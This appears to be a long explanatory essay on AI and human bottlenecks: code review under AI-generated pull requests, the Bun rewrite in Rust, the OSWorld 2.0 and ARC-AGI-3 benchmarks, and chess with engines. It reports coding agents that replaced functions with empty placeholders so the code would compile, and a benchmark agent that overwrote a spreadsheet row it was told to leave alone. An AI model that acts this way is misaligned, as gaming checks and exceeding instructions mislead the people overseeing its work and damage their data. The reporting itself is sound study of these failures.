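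Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped to review Zero Energy's design, warned against treating the result as proof that a model could get past a capable security team. But he thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports his view that defenders could detect such attacks, though detection helps only if they react in time. The article gives GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run as 5 hours and 18 minutes. If a company's security staff go home at six, such a run could start after they leave and finish long before they return.

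## Code written faster than people can review it

When an agent takes over a simulated network, its success is clear without anyone reading its work. Ordinary software work is harder to check. A developer who asks an AI system for code faces the translation overhead twice, first when she states what she wants and again when she checks whether the code does it.

A developer can now ask an AI model in one sentence for code that lets customers pay in instalments, instead of writing several hundred lines herself. But that sentence doesn't specify what happens when a card expires halfway through, or whether a refund cancels the remaining payments. The model fills in these details, and she can find out how only by reading the code or trying it out.

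### From a change to a release

Software teams keep their code in a shared store called a repository. A developer makes a private copy, or branch, and saves her changes to it in small steps called commits. When she has finished, she opens a pull request to ask colleagues to inspect the change and merge it into the main version. A colleague can comment, ask for corrections or approve. If a merged change causes trouble, the team can undo, or revert, it. From time to time the team packages the main version as a release for users to install.

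### A company that doubled its pull requests

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests per person within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools and set no limit on their use. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

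The number of pull requests the average active developer opened each month more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as AI-authored. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces.

AI probably doesn't account for the whole doubling. When the researchers compared each developer with colleagues in the same months, they put the gain at about 1.46 times, and some of their other methods gave less. Developers opened about 12 per cent more pull requests when they started using AI, and twice as many only after about nine months. The researchers could not separate the effects of practice and better models, because the models improved while developers were gaining experience.

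The company had also grown, so it had 3.1 times as many pull requests in total but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A reviewer wrote a comment on it | 39% | 21% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |
| The team merged it | 91% | 85% |

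Throughout the period, about half of all pull requests got a human approval with no comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month, both before and after the rise. The company kept up by having work bypass its human reviewers, who did not get faster. Among pull requests that did receive human comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the rise and about 73 in 2026.

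Reviewing code takes longer than reading it because the reviewer has to work out what each line does to code that isn't in front of her, and what the author intended. In April 2026 the average developer changed 12,505 lines. Even at a generous ten words a line, someone could read all of them at the speed of ordinary prose in about nine hours, so reading speed doesn't explain why reviewers can't keep up. When an AI system wrote the change, the colleague who submitted it may not know its effects or intent either. Allowing for author, month and size, pull requests by AI took about 20 per cent longer to go from the first human review to a merge.

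### Whether thinner review did any harm

The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Developers who submitted AI-written changes were also no more likely to follow them with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat both results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though the share of pull requests that never merged rose from 9 to 15 per cent.

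Neither measure is strong. A merge rate means little once an AI tool does most of the checking. A revert rate misses faults nobody has noticed, and it falls as harmless changes are added, even if the number of faulty ones stays the same. The researchers had no data on outages, or on how hard the code will be to change in two years. The setting was also favourable, because the engineers had unlimited AI tools, which few companies provide.

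Elsewhere, people seem to be reviewing about as often but less thoroughly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People kept reviewing about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors equally. Comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request, including those apparently written without AI.

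Volunteers in open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and propose changes, check even less. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79 per cent of the merged pull requests that a person had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little stake in a project got such changes approved faster than its core members did, though one would expect a project to check strangers' work more carefully.

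### Seventeen times the code, 1.3 times the releases

Merging code is only a step towards software that people can use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, to see how far the extra code got towards reaching users. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, because some of the adopter's contemporaries were probably using AI privately.

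AI tools that complete lines as a developer types increased commits by about 40 per cent. Adding agents that edit code while the developer watches brought the total increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work unsupervised brought it to 180 per cent. The effect on other measures of output depended on how close each was to the finished product.

| Output after adopting all three kinds of tool | Multiple of earlier level |
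|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The 30 per cent rise in releases is less certain than the others. The researchers could measure it only for developers who had already published a release in the weeks before adoption, and most had not. They also counted a release with five new features the same as a release with one, so some of the missing output may be in bigger releases.

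App stores provide a check on that possibility. Demirer and colleagues counted new applications in four of them, including Apple's and Google's. The number has risen overall since mid-2025, though the increase varied widely between stores. But total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The new applications may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The data don't show which is true, and they don't cover software that companies write for their own use.

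### Amdahl's law for a whole project

Amdahl's law holds beyond parallel processors, for any job in which only some of the work gets faster. Suppose a project takes time *T*, and AI makes a fraction *f* of it *n* times faster. The rest still takes (1 − *f*)*T*, and the faster part now takes *fT*/*n*. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

*T* / ((1 − *f*)*T* + *fT*/*n*) = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

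If writing code is 30 per cent of the time it takes to deliver a feature, and AI makes the writing ten times faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 / (0.7 + 0.3/10) = 1 / 0.73 ≈ 1.37

Even if the writing took no time at all, the speed-up would be only 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

The law assumes that the other steps take as long as before. Suppose a 100-hour project has 30 hours of writing, 20 of review and 50 of everything else, such as deciding what to build. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the project takes 73 hours. But if review also takes twice as long, because there is more code and the reviewers know it less well, the project takes 3 + 40 + 50 = 93 hours, a speed-up of only 1.08 times. If review takes more than 47 hours, the project takes longer than it would have without AI.

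Demirer and colleagues use a related formula, which allows one kind of work to stand in partly for another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is close to zero, the two must come in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, and extra frames are useless. Let θ be the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when the supply of code rises by 1 per cent. If human effort at that stage stays the same and σ is below 1, an unlimited supply of code raises the stage's output by at most a factor of

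(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

At σ = ½ the limit is 1/(1 − θ), the same form as Amdahl's law. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25 for software, so if θ is 0.3, unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 13 per cent. The real limit is probably higher, because developers would move some of the time they saved into reviewing. The estimate also describes the tools of 2022 to 2025, and an agent that can prepare a release by itself would change it.

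### Experienced developers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested how AI affects developers' speed. As Dubach recounts on his personal website, sixteen experienced open-source developers supplied 246 real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Comparing developers who chose to use AI with those who didn't can mislead, because the two groups may differ in other ways. The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster.

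AI can slow developers down even when it writes code very quickly. A developer who knows a project well may need ten minutes to make a change, and longer than that to describe it, wait for the AI, read the result and correct it. A study by He and colleagues is consistent with this. AI raised developers' output by 44 per cent in repositories that the company had created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, a rise too small to distinguish from chance. Old code tends to depend on decisions that nobody wrote down, which makes it harder to tell a model what to do. But the newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause of the difference.

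A second METR trial has partly superseded the first. METR (2026) gives the 95 per cent interval for the original slowdown as 2 to 39 per cent. The second trial began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial were 18 per cent faster with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. The 47 new developers were 4 per cent faster, with an interval from 15 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

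METR considers even these figures unreliable, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. The trial therefore lost the tasks on which AI helped most, so it probably underestimates how much AI helps. Some participants also worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

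The amount of code is a poor substitute for a trial. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. He concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled the total output of Anthropic's researchers. His argument assumes that a line of code today is worth as much as a line from before 2025, and he notes that others at METR disagree with him. That assumption would be badly wrong on GitHub, where 17.3 times the code yielded 1.3 times the releases.

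### The Bun port

In May 2026 one engineer, Jarred Sumner, used AI to produce over a million lines of code faster than anyone could have read them. Sumner created Bun, a program that developers use to run and package JavaScript code, and wrote it in the programming language Zig. Zig programmers have to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused a long list of crashes and leaks in Bun. Rust, another language, releases most memory automatically, and its compiler (the program that turns code into something a computer can run) rejects many of the remaining mistakes.

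Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used an early version of its model Claude Fable 5, so he has an interest in the outcome. The translation went through several stages:

1. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and the model turned the discussion into a written guide.
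2. He tested the procedure on 3 of the 1,448 files. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults, and a fourth made corrections.
3. He ran the procedure on every file. At its peak Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and none of the code worked yet.
4. Agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, then the failures in Bun's existing tests, until every test passed on all six of the platforms that Bun supports.

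He ran about 50 automated workflows, at most four at a time, with 16 copies of Claude in each. He estimated that the computing would have cost $165,000 at list prices, and that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the same work. The one-year figure is a guess, since nobody tried doing it that way, but he had written much of the original code.

The change that Sumner merged added 1,009,272 lines. At ten words a line, reading it once at the speed of prose would take about 18 working weeks. Bun's tests did most of the checking instead. A test runs part of the program and compares the result with the right answer. For example, a test might check that sorting 3, 1, 2 gives 1, 2, 3. Bun's suite makes more than a million such comparisons on each of the main platforms. The tests don't depend on the language the program is written in, so the team could run the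 same ones on the old version and the new one.

Sumner still read a good deal. He checked the guide, watched the agents' output, compared many Zig and Rust files side by side, and confirmed that the tests were not being skipped. When he found a fault, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Early on, for instance, he asked the agents to make everything compile, and they replaced the troublesome functions with empty placeholders, which compiled but did nothing. He told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds, and he says the problem stopped within hours.

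Sumner lists 19 known faults that the port introduced and the tests missed, all of them since fixed. In one, a line of Zig both checked a result and carried out a necessary step. The equivalent line in Rust looks almost the same, but Rust leaves such checks out of the version that users receive, so the step disappeared too. A person comparing the two files could easily have missed the difference. Sumner also says the new version fixes 128 bugs that the old one still has.

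Some outside evidence supports his account. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, searched his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found the names of 563 Rust files from Bun. This confirms that Anthropic uses the port in a product with many users, but it doesn't show that the code will be easy to maintain.

The port also suited AI unusually well, because the old program already specified in detail what the new one should do. Sumner had to explain little beyond how to translate it. A developer adding instalment payments has no old version to copy and no tests to check the new feature against.

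### Removing the reviewer or relying on her

One response to these cases is to take people out of the process because they are the slow step. If writing and review together take up half of a project's time, and AI makes both ten times faster, the project speeds up by 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times, compared with 1.37 when only the 30 per cent spent on writing gets faster. The company that He and colleagues studied moved some way in this direction without an obvious rise in faults, and late in the study it began letting AI approve some changes outright. About half of its pull requests had been getting silent approval even before the mandate, so some of the human review it gave up may have had little effect.

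The opposite response is that people supply the standard the machines check their work against. The Bun agents could work without a human reading their code because the team had already built a million comparisons that defined a correct result. When the agents were told to make the code compile, they did so in a way that Sumner plainly didn't intend. The app-store figures suggest that more software is not worth much unless someone has judged correctly what people need. On this view, Amdahl's fixed 70 per cent includes the most valuable work in the project.

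Reviewing code also teaches the reviewer how the system works, a benefit that revert rates don't measure. A team that stops reading its code may do well for a year and then find that nobody knows enough to say what the next change should do. The problem would appear when people write instructions for the AI, and it would look like they had specified the change badly.

The existing studies can't settle this, because companies chose which changes people would not review. A team could learn more by sending every change through AI review and then randomly choosing which ones a person also reads. It would need to count outages and security flaws for a year or more, and measure how long developers take to modify each piece of code later. If the changes no person read did just as well, human review would be worth dropping.

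Researchers could also plant two kinds of faults in the changes: code that fails to do what the request says, and code that correctly follows a mistaken request, such as one for a refund rule that lets customers keep both the goods and the money. AI reviewers may catch nearly all of the broken code. If people still catch more of the bad requests than AI does, a company would do better to have its engineers check what they ask for and leave most of the line-by-line reading to AI.

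## Screens and puzzles designed for people

The agents that translated Bun worked on text files, which a program can read and change directly. Much other digital work happens in windows, menus and web pages designed for human eyes and hands. There the machine has the translation overhead, because it must interpret a picture of the screen and then turn its decision into a click in the right place. People should do better in such settings, and in several tests they have.

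### How an agent uses a screen

An agent that operates a computer usually repeats one cycle:

1. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model.
2. The model works out what the screenshot shows, such as an expenses form with an empty date field.
3. The model chooses an action, such as a click 412 pixels across and 230 down, and the harness carries it out.
4. The harness waits for the program to respond.
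5. The harness takes another screenshot.

Interpretation and waiting take up most of an AI agent's time on computer tasks. In tests for *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of computer tasks from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, the testing software paused for 3 seconds after each action. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps per task when it took one action at a time, so the pauses alone added about 16 minutes to each task.

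AI agents can misclick because they aim imprecisely or because the screen changes before they act. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes how AppAgent, a smartphone agent, can pick the right button and still fail because it taps slightly to one side. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an advertisement drifts across a travel-booking page. The agent clicks where the close button was in its screenshot, but the advertisement has since moved. If it drifts at 50 pixels a second and the agent needs 8 seconds to act, the click lands 400 pixels away. A person with a 0.2-second delay is only 10 pixels behind, and she corrects her aim as her hand moves.

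One remedy is to let the model send several actions for each screenshot. This cut Claude Opus 4.8's average from 190 cycles to 103, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 18.5 to 20.6 per cent. The remedy doesn't help with the drifting advertisement, because the agent can't see the screen between those actions.

### An afternoon's office work

*OSWorld 2.0* contains 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The original OSWorld tasks took about two minutes, and the best agents complete around 80 per cent of them. In one new task, the agent files an expenses claim on an old web portal. It has to follow a written guide, find receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges and recover the claimant's details from an earlier report. A new email arrives partway through and changes what the claim should contain. Some of the evidence conflicts, and the agent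 is supposed to ask the user about it.

The best agent in June 2026 was Claude Opus 4.8, which completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks. It scored 54.8 per cent when the researchers gave credit for partly finished work. Each task has about 27 checkpoints, and a task counts as complete only if the agent passes all of them. An agent that passed each of 27 checkpoints with a probability of 0.95, independently, would earn 95 per cent partial credit but complete only

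0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.25

or a quarter of its tasks. The real failures weren't independent. At 54.8 per cent a checkpoint, the same sum gives less than one completed task in ten million, so the agent must have done some tasks very well and others badly.

The agent's reported costs were also high. Claude Opus 4.8 used about $72 of computing per task, and because it completed about one task in five, each completed task cost about $350. A person who needs 1.6 hours per task could charge $45 an hour for the same $72, and would presumably complete more than one task in five.

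Longer tasks were harder for agents. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 per cent of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. But among the small group of tasks that a person can do in under half an hour, only 11 per cent were easy for agents and 44 per cent were hard. The researchers attribute this to tasks such as closing the drifting advertisement or looking at an edited video to check that it came out right.

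But they don't think clicking was the main problem. The agents more often lost track of an instruction, overlooked a message that arrived during the work, guessed when they should have asked, or submitted the result without checking it. They spent less than 7 per cent of their effort finding and repairing their own mistakes.

This comparison includes little evidence about human performance. Two annotators completed each task and recorded how long a skilled user would need, and the team removed any task that remained infeasible or ambiguous. This shows that people can do the tasks, but not how often someone new to a task would pass all 27 checkpoints. Many people would surely make a mistake somewhere in an expenses claim.

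### Why 72.6 per cent isn't 20.6 per cent

In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0. According to Steel.dev, which keeps a public table of such scores, this is a partial score and should be compared with the June figure of 54.8 per cent, so the score did not more than triple in three months, as it might appear. OpenAI also used a later release of the benchmark, ran only its offline part, and reported the best result across the model's reasoning-effort settings.

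Two later entries in the table include strict scores. Simular, which helped create the benchmark, reports that its own agent earned 73.0 per cent partial credit and completed 28.25 per cent of tasks, at $15.70 a task. Anthropic reports 77.9 per cent partial credit and 41.7 per cent of tasks completed for Claude Fable 5.1, but it modified some of the tasks and the grading. These are the companies' own figures. Strict completion seems to have risen a good deal since June, but it is unclear by how much.

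In OpenAI's run, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes a task in a simulation of real delays, while a skilled person needs about 96 minutes for the median task in the full set. This is weak evidence that an agent can be faster than a person even when it works through a screen designed for people, because the sets of tasks differ and the agent's work was incomplete.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of video games of the same name, which the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. There are no instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the coloured shapes are, what the keys do and how to win. Each level builds on what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out words,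 numbers and familiar symbols, so that players need only basic ideas such as objects, gravity and symmetry.

The games wait for the player to move, so quick reflexes don't matter. The score depends on how many actions the player uses. If a person needs *h* actions to finish a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI earns

(*h*/*a*)²

with a cap on the credit for beating the person. An AI that needs twice as many actions therefore earns 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many would earn 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. The time and computing that the AI spends between moves don't count at all. This deprives it of its usual advantage of doing more per second, since trying a thousand moves quickly ruins its score. It also lets the AI think for as long as it likes about each one.

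To set *h*, the foundation paid members of the public in San Francisco to play games they had never seen, with ten people on each game. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who finished it, using the higher of the two middle values if the number of finishers is even. For example, if four of the ten finish, in 20, 30, 40 and 60 actions, the baseline is 40, and the six who didn't finish don't affect it.

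When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the foundation reported that people could solve all of the games, while the best AI, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. momom2, a forum commenter, called this contrast "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen their measure to produce the result. The objection has some force, because the foundation kept only 135 of the 414 candidate games it tried, and it kept a game only if at least two people finished it. Its claim about people therefore means that some people can solve each game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the published records of human play to estimate that the average tester would score about 48 per cent. That is still far above 0.5 per cent, so the choice of measure exaggerated the human lead in March but did not create it.

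### What the harness remembers

In July OpenAI found that part of the gap came from ARC Prize's harness. Current models reason privately before they reply, but the harness kept only the replies, so at every turn the model had to work out the game again from its earlier moves and brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold at most 42 frames. A person in the same position would forget her reasons after every move, and after a few dozen moves would start to forget the moves too.

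OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised material instead of deleting it, a step it calls compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted such settings as fair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but allows general settings that every customer can use.

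ARC Prize has since reported results both ways. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarises long records.

| Month (2026) | Model | What the harness keeps | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | notes | private | 0.5% |
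| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | notes | private | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | notes | public | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | notes and reasoning | public | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | notes | private | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | notes and reasoning | private | 99.9% |

People often compared the 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this comparison combines two changes. On the same harness, the newer model raised the score from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent. Keeping that model but switching to a harness with better memory raised it from 62.7 to 99.9. On the second harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to none, higher than its score at maximum effort on the first.

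ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the Provider Adapter, the model also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out the rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that an AI able to solve the games would still need much more exploration than a person.

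People were still much cheaper. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. A human tester cost roughly $13 a game, plus a $5 bonus for solving it.

Other companies caught up within weeks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, then 97.72 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 99.09 for Gemini 4 Carbon in November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 100 a week later, though *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra needed the provider's adapter to do so. Smaller and cheaper models remained far behind people. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82 per cent in October and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.81, though both had scored above 60 on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles that the player solves without exploring.

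### Interfaces built for agents

A screen is an awkward way to give information to a program, and the OSWorld 2.0 agents often bypassed it when they could. GPT-5.5 spent 78 per cent of its effort on code, files and programming interfaces, which let one program send exact requests to another. Across their runs, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks. Correcting the dates on forty invoices through a form might take eighty clicks and entries, and the pauses alone might take four minutes, while a short script makes all the changes in one action.

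Developers increasingly let agents use both graphical interfaces and text commands. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes an agent that can click and type in OSWorld 2.0's desktop and run text commands on the same machine. ARTEMIS's mixed results in the university security test show why an agent can need both. In Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional work, only about a third of the public tasks rely mainly on graphical software.

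The same thing happened with the games. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) notes that a harness can present a game as a picture, a grid of symbols, a summary of objects or a list of what changed, and that the benchmark doesn't specify which. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first milestone prize to Tufa Labs, whose small open model receives the game as Python variables and plays by running code. According to Faisal, the same team won the year's ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 per cent. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write programs, it built tools for each game, including a maze solver, a combat solver and a script that compared its predictions with what happened.

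If the owners of software follow the same course, the extra work of translation will fall on people again. Suppose a supplier closes its ordering website and takes orders only through a programming interface. A buyer who used to tick boxes now has to send a product code, a quantity and a date in exactly the right fields, or pay for an agent to do it. Checking the agent's work would also be harder, because a person can watch an agent fill in a form and stop it at the wrong box, but can't easily watch it rewrite a file.

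In one OSWorld 2.0 task, GPT-5.5 had to add approved purchases to a spreadsheet. It edited the underlying file directly and overwrote a row it was supposed to leave alone. In a video-editing task, it tried to make the film look like the target but neglected the editing timeline, which a person would need to change the film later.

The change may be slow. OSWorld built its own copies of banking, email and other sites partly because real ones block automated visitors. A company that earns money when people view its pages has little reason to let agents skip them.

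### Quick learning or a good fit

The human lead in these tests has two possible explanations. People may be better at learning something new from a little experience, an advantage that would carry over to any unfamiliar job. Or the tests may present information in a form that suits human eyes, in which case the lead would disappear if the form changed.

In March ARC Prize argued for the first explanation. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero in the ordinary set-up and 97.1 per cent with a harness from Duke University. In another game it scored zero with either. The foundation concluded that neither the models' perception nor the format in which they sent their moves was limiting their performance. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) takes the opposite view in its subtitle, "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3". The Duke result can't settle the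 question, because that harness lets the model run code on its past observations, and the code may have handled some of the perception.

The form probably matters, because the models receive each frame as text, while people see a coloured picture and take in most of it at a glance. At ordinary reading speed, 4,096 characters would take a person about three and a half minutes. Even a quick learner would probably do very badly if she had to play from the text. Recordings that match what players say aloud to each move, such as those in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), may eventually show how much people infer and how much they just see.

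But since March, the first explanation has weakened more than the second. Working from text, GPT-6 Astra learned games it had not seen before in fewer actions than the typical successful person needed. The remaining argument concerns situations unlike the games, such as that of a new employee learning which of her manager's requests are urgent, who has no fixed rules to follow and can't undo a mistake. ARC Prize itself stresses that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

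Neither explanation accounts well for the failures on OSWorld 2.0. An agent that reads every window perfectly can still forget, two hundred steps later, that a message changed the budget. The harness results suggest that better memory may remove some of this difficulty with long jobs. The strict scores have risen since June, from 20.6 per cent to perhaps 41.7 per cent on modified tasks. How far that is from human performance is unknown, because the published human figure is a time, not a score. To find out, someone would have to give the 108 tasks to office workers who had never seen them and mark their work against the same checkpoints.

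## Chess players working with engines

An office worker can use an AI agent to file an expenses claim rather than compete with the agent. Licklider recommended this kind of partnership in 1960, and chess probably has the longest public record of how well it works. Every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so players soon learn whether a partner is helping.

Chess programs, which players call engines, were weak for a long time. In 1985 Garry Kasparov, who became world champion that year, played 32 computers at once and beat them all. In 1997 he lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second. By 2010, a $50 program could crush most grandmasters, the players who hold the game's highest title, according to *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010).

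### The amateurs who won in 2005

In 1998 Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which each man had a PC running an engine of his choice. Kasparov hoped that combining human strategy with machine calculation would produce the best chess ever played. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games, but with the computers they drew 3–3. The engines caught both men's tactical blunders, so Kasparov lost his usual advantage in calculation. The match had just six games, and neither man played against an engine on its own, so it suggests only that giving two people similar tools can narrow the gap between them.

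The website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament in 2005 that allowed any kind of help. Several grandmasters entered with computers, and the chess supercomputer Hydra also competed. Hydra's 16- and 32-processor machines were both eliminated early, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). When four teams were left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess player on the planet.

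Four days later two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the tournament. Their ratings were about 1,000 points below those of the grandmasters they had faced. Under the Elo system, which chess uses for ratings, a player who is *d* points weaker should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

points a game, with a win worth 1 and a draw ½. For *d* = 1,000 this is about 0.003, or one point in 300 games. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that the two beat a Russian grandmaster and his strong human partner 2.5–1.5 in the final. Many people suspected that Kasparov had helped them. He denied it, and joked that the rules would probably have covered help from the devil.

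Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They had three ordinary computers, and for each difficult move they did roughly the following:

1. They picked candidate moves, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or from what the engines agreed on.
2. Each man investigated different candidates with the engines.
3. When one of them found something strong, they looked at it together and compared the engines' verdicts.

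They also knew which kinds of position each engine misjudged, and Stephen had tried the opening of the decisive game in hundreds of earlier games. At move 23 of that game, almost every engine recommended a pawn move, but the two men moved their queen because they thought it would make their opponent misplace his own queen. They won, though the pawn move might have won too.

Kasparov concluded that weak players with a machine and a "better process" could beat a strong computer, and even strong players who used their machines less well. The tournament is consistent with this, but it's weak evidence. The final had one decisive game and three draws, and in an earlier match the amateurs had reached a position they thought was probably lost. "Process" also includes preparing openings, comparing several engines and managing the clock, and nobody tested these separately.

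Two years later, an engine playing alone did better. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that a 32-processor machine playing by itself came first among 112 participants and qualified for the final with nine others. It finished only sixth in the final, according to Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007). The winners were Vasik Rajlich, who had written one of the strongest engines of the time, and his wife Iweta, an international master. People could still add something in 2007, though Rajlich's experience of writing an engine probably helped.

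### Correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, players send each other their moves, originally by post, and may think about one move for days or weeks. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), which runs the world championship, allows engines. With so much time per move, reading and typing slowly is almost no disadvantage. If slowness were people's only handicap, their judgement should still affect the results here.

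For some years, correspondence chess players could improve on their engines' choices. Jon Edwards of the United States, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship in 2022, gives examples in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). In one game the engines favoured castling, which won a pawn but led to an ending that the other side could hold by blocking the pawns. Edwards found a rook move that led to a winning ending, too many moves ahead for the engines of the time to find. An engine that stops its search after a certain number of moves can't take account of what happens beyond that point, a weakness known as the horizon effect.

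In 2017 Edwards beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a bishop move he had prepared before the game began. A quick engine search shows that the move loses a piece, but White has a winning sacrifice several moves later. Edwards calls the discovery "human inspired and computer confirmed". A month after the game ended, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position and played a different move.

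Edwards thinks neural-network engines ended this period within about two years. In the 32nd final he tried to beat Sergey Osipov with a plan that needed Black to advance one pawn to a particular square. After 37 moves of manoeuvring, the pawn was two squares short. Edwards believed he could force it forward again, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules let a player claim a draw after 50 such moves. He tried something else and drew on move 119.

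The American correspondence league CCLA has counted the results of the first 32 world finals, and the ICCF has published those of the 33rd.

| World final | Years | Games | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 85 | 25.9% |
| 10th | 1978–84 | 120 | 43.3% |
| 15th | 1996–2002 | 120 | 35.8% |
| 20th | 2004–11 | 105 | 67.6% |
| 25th | 2009–13 | 120 | 75.0% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 136 | 93.4% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 136 | 87.5% |
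| 33rd | 2022–25 | 136 | 92.6% |

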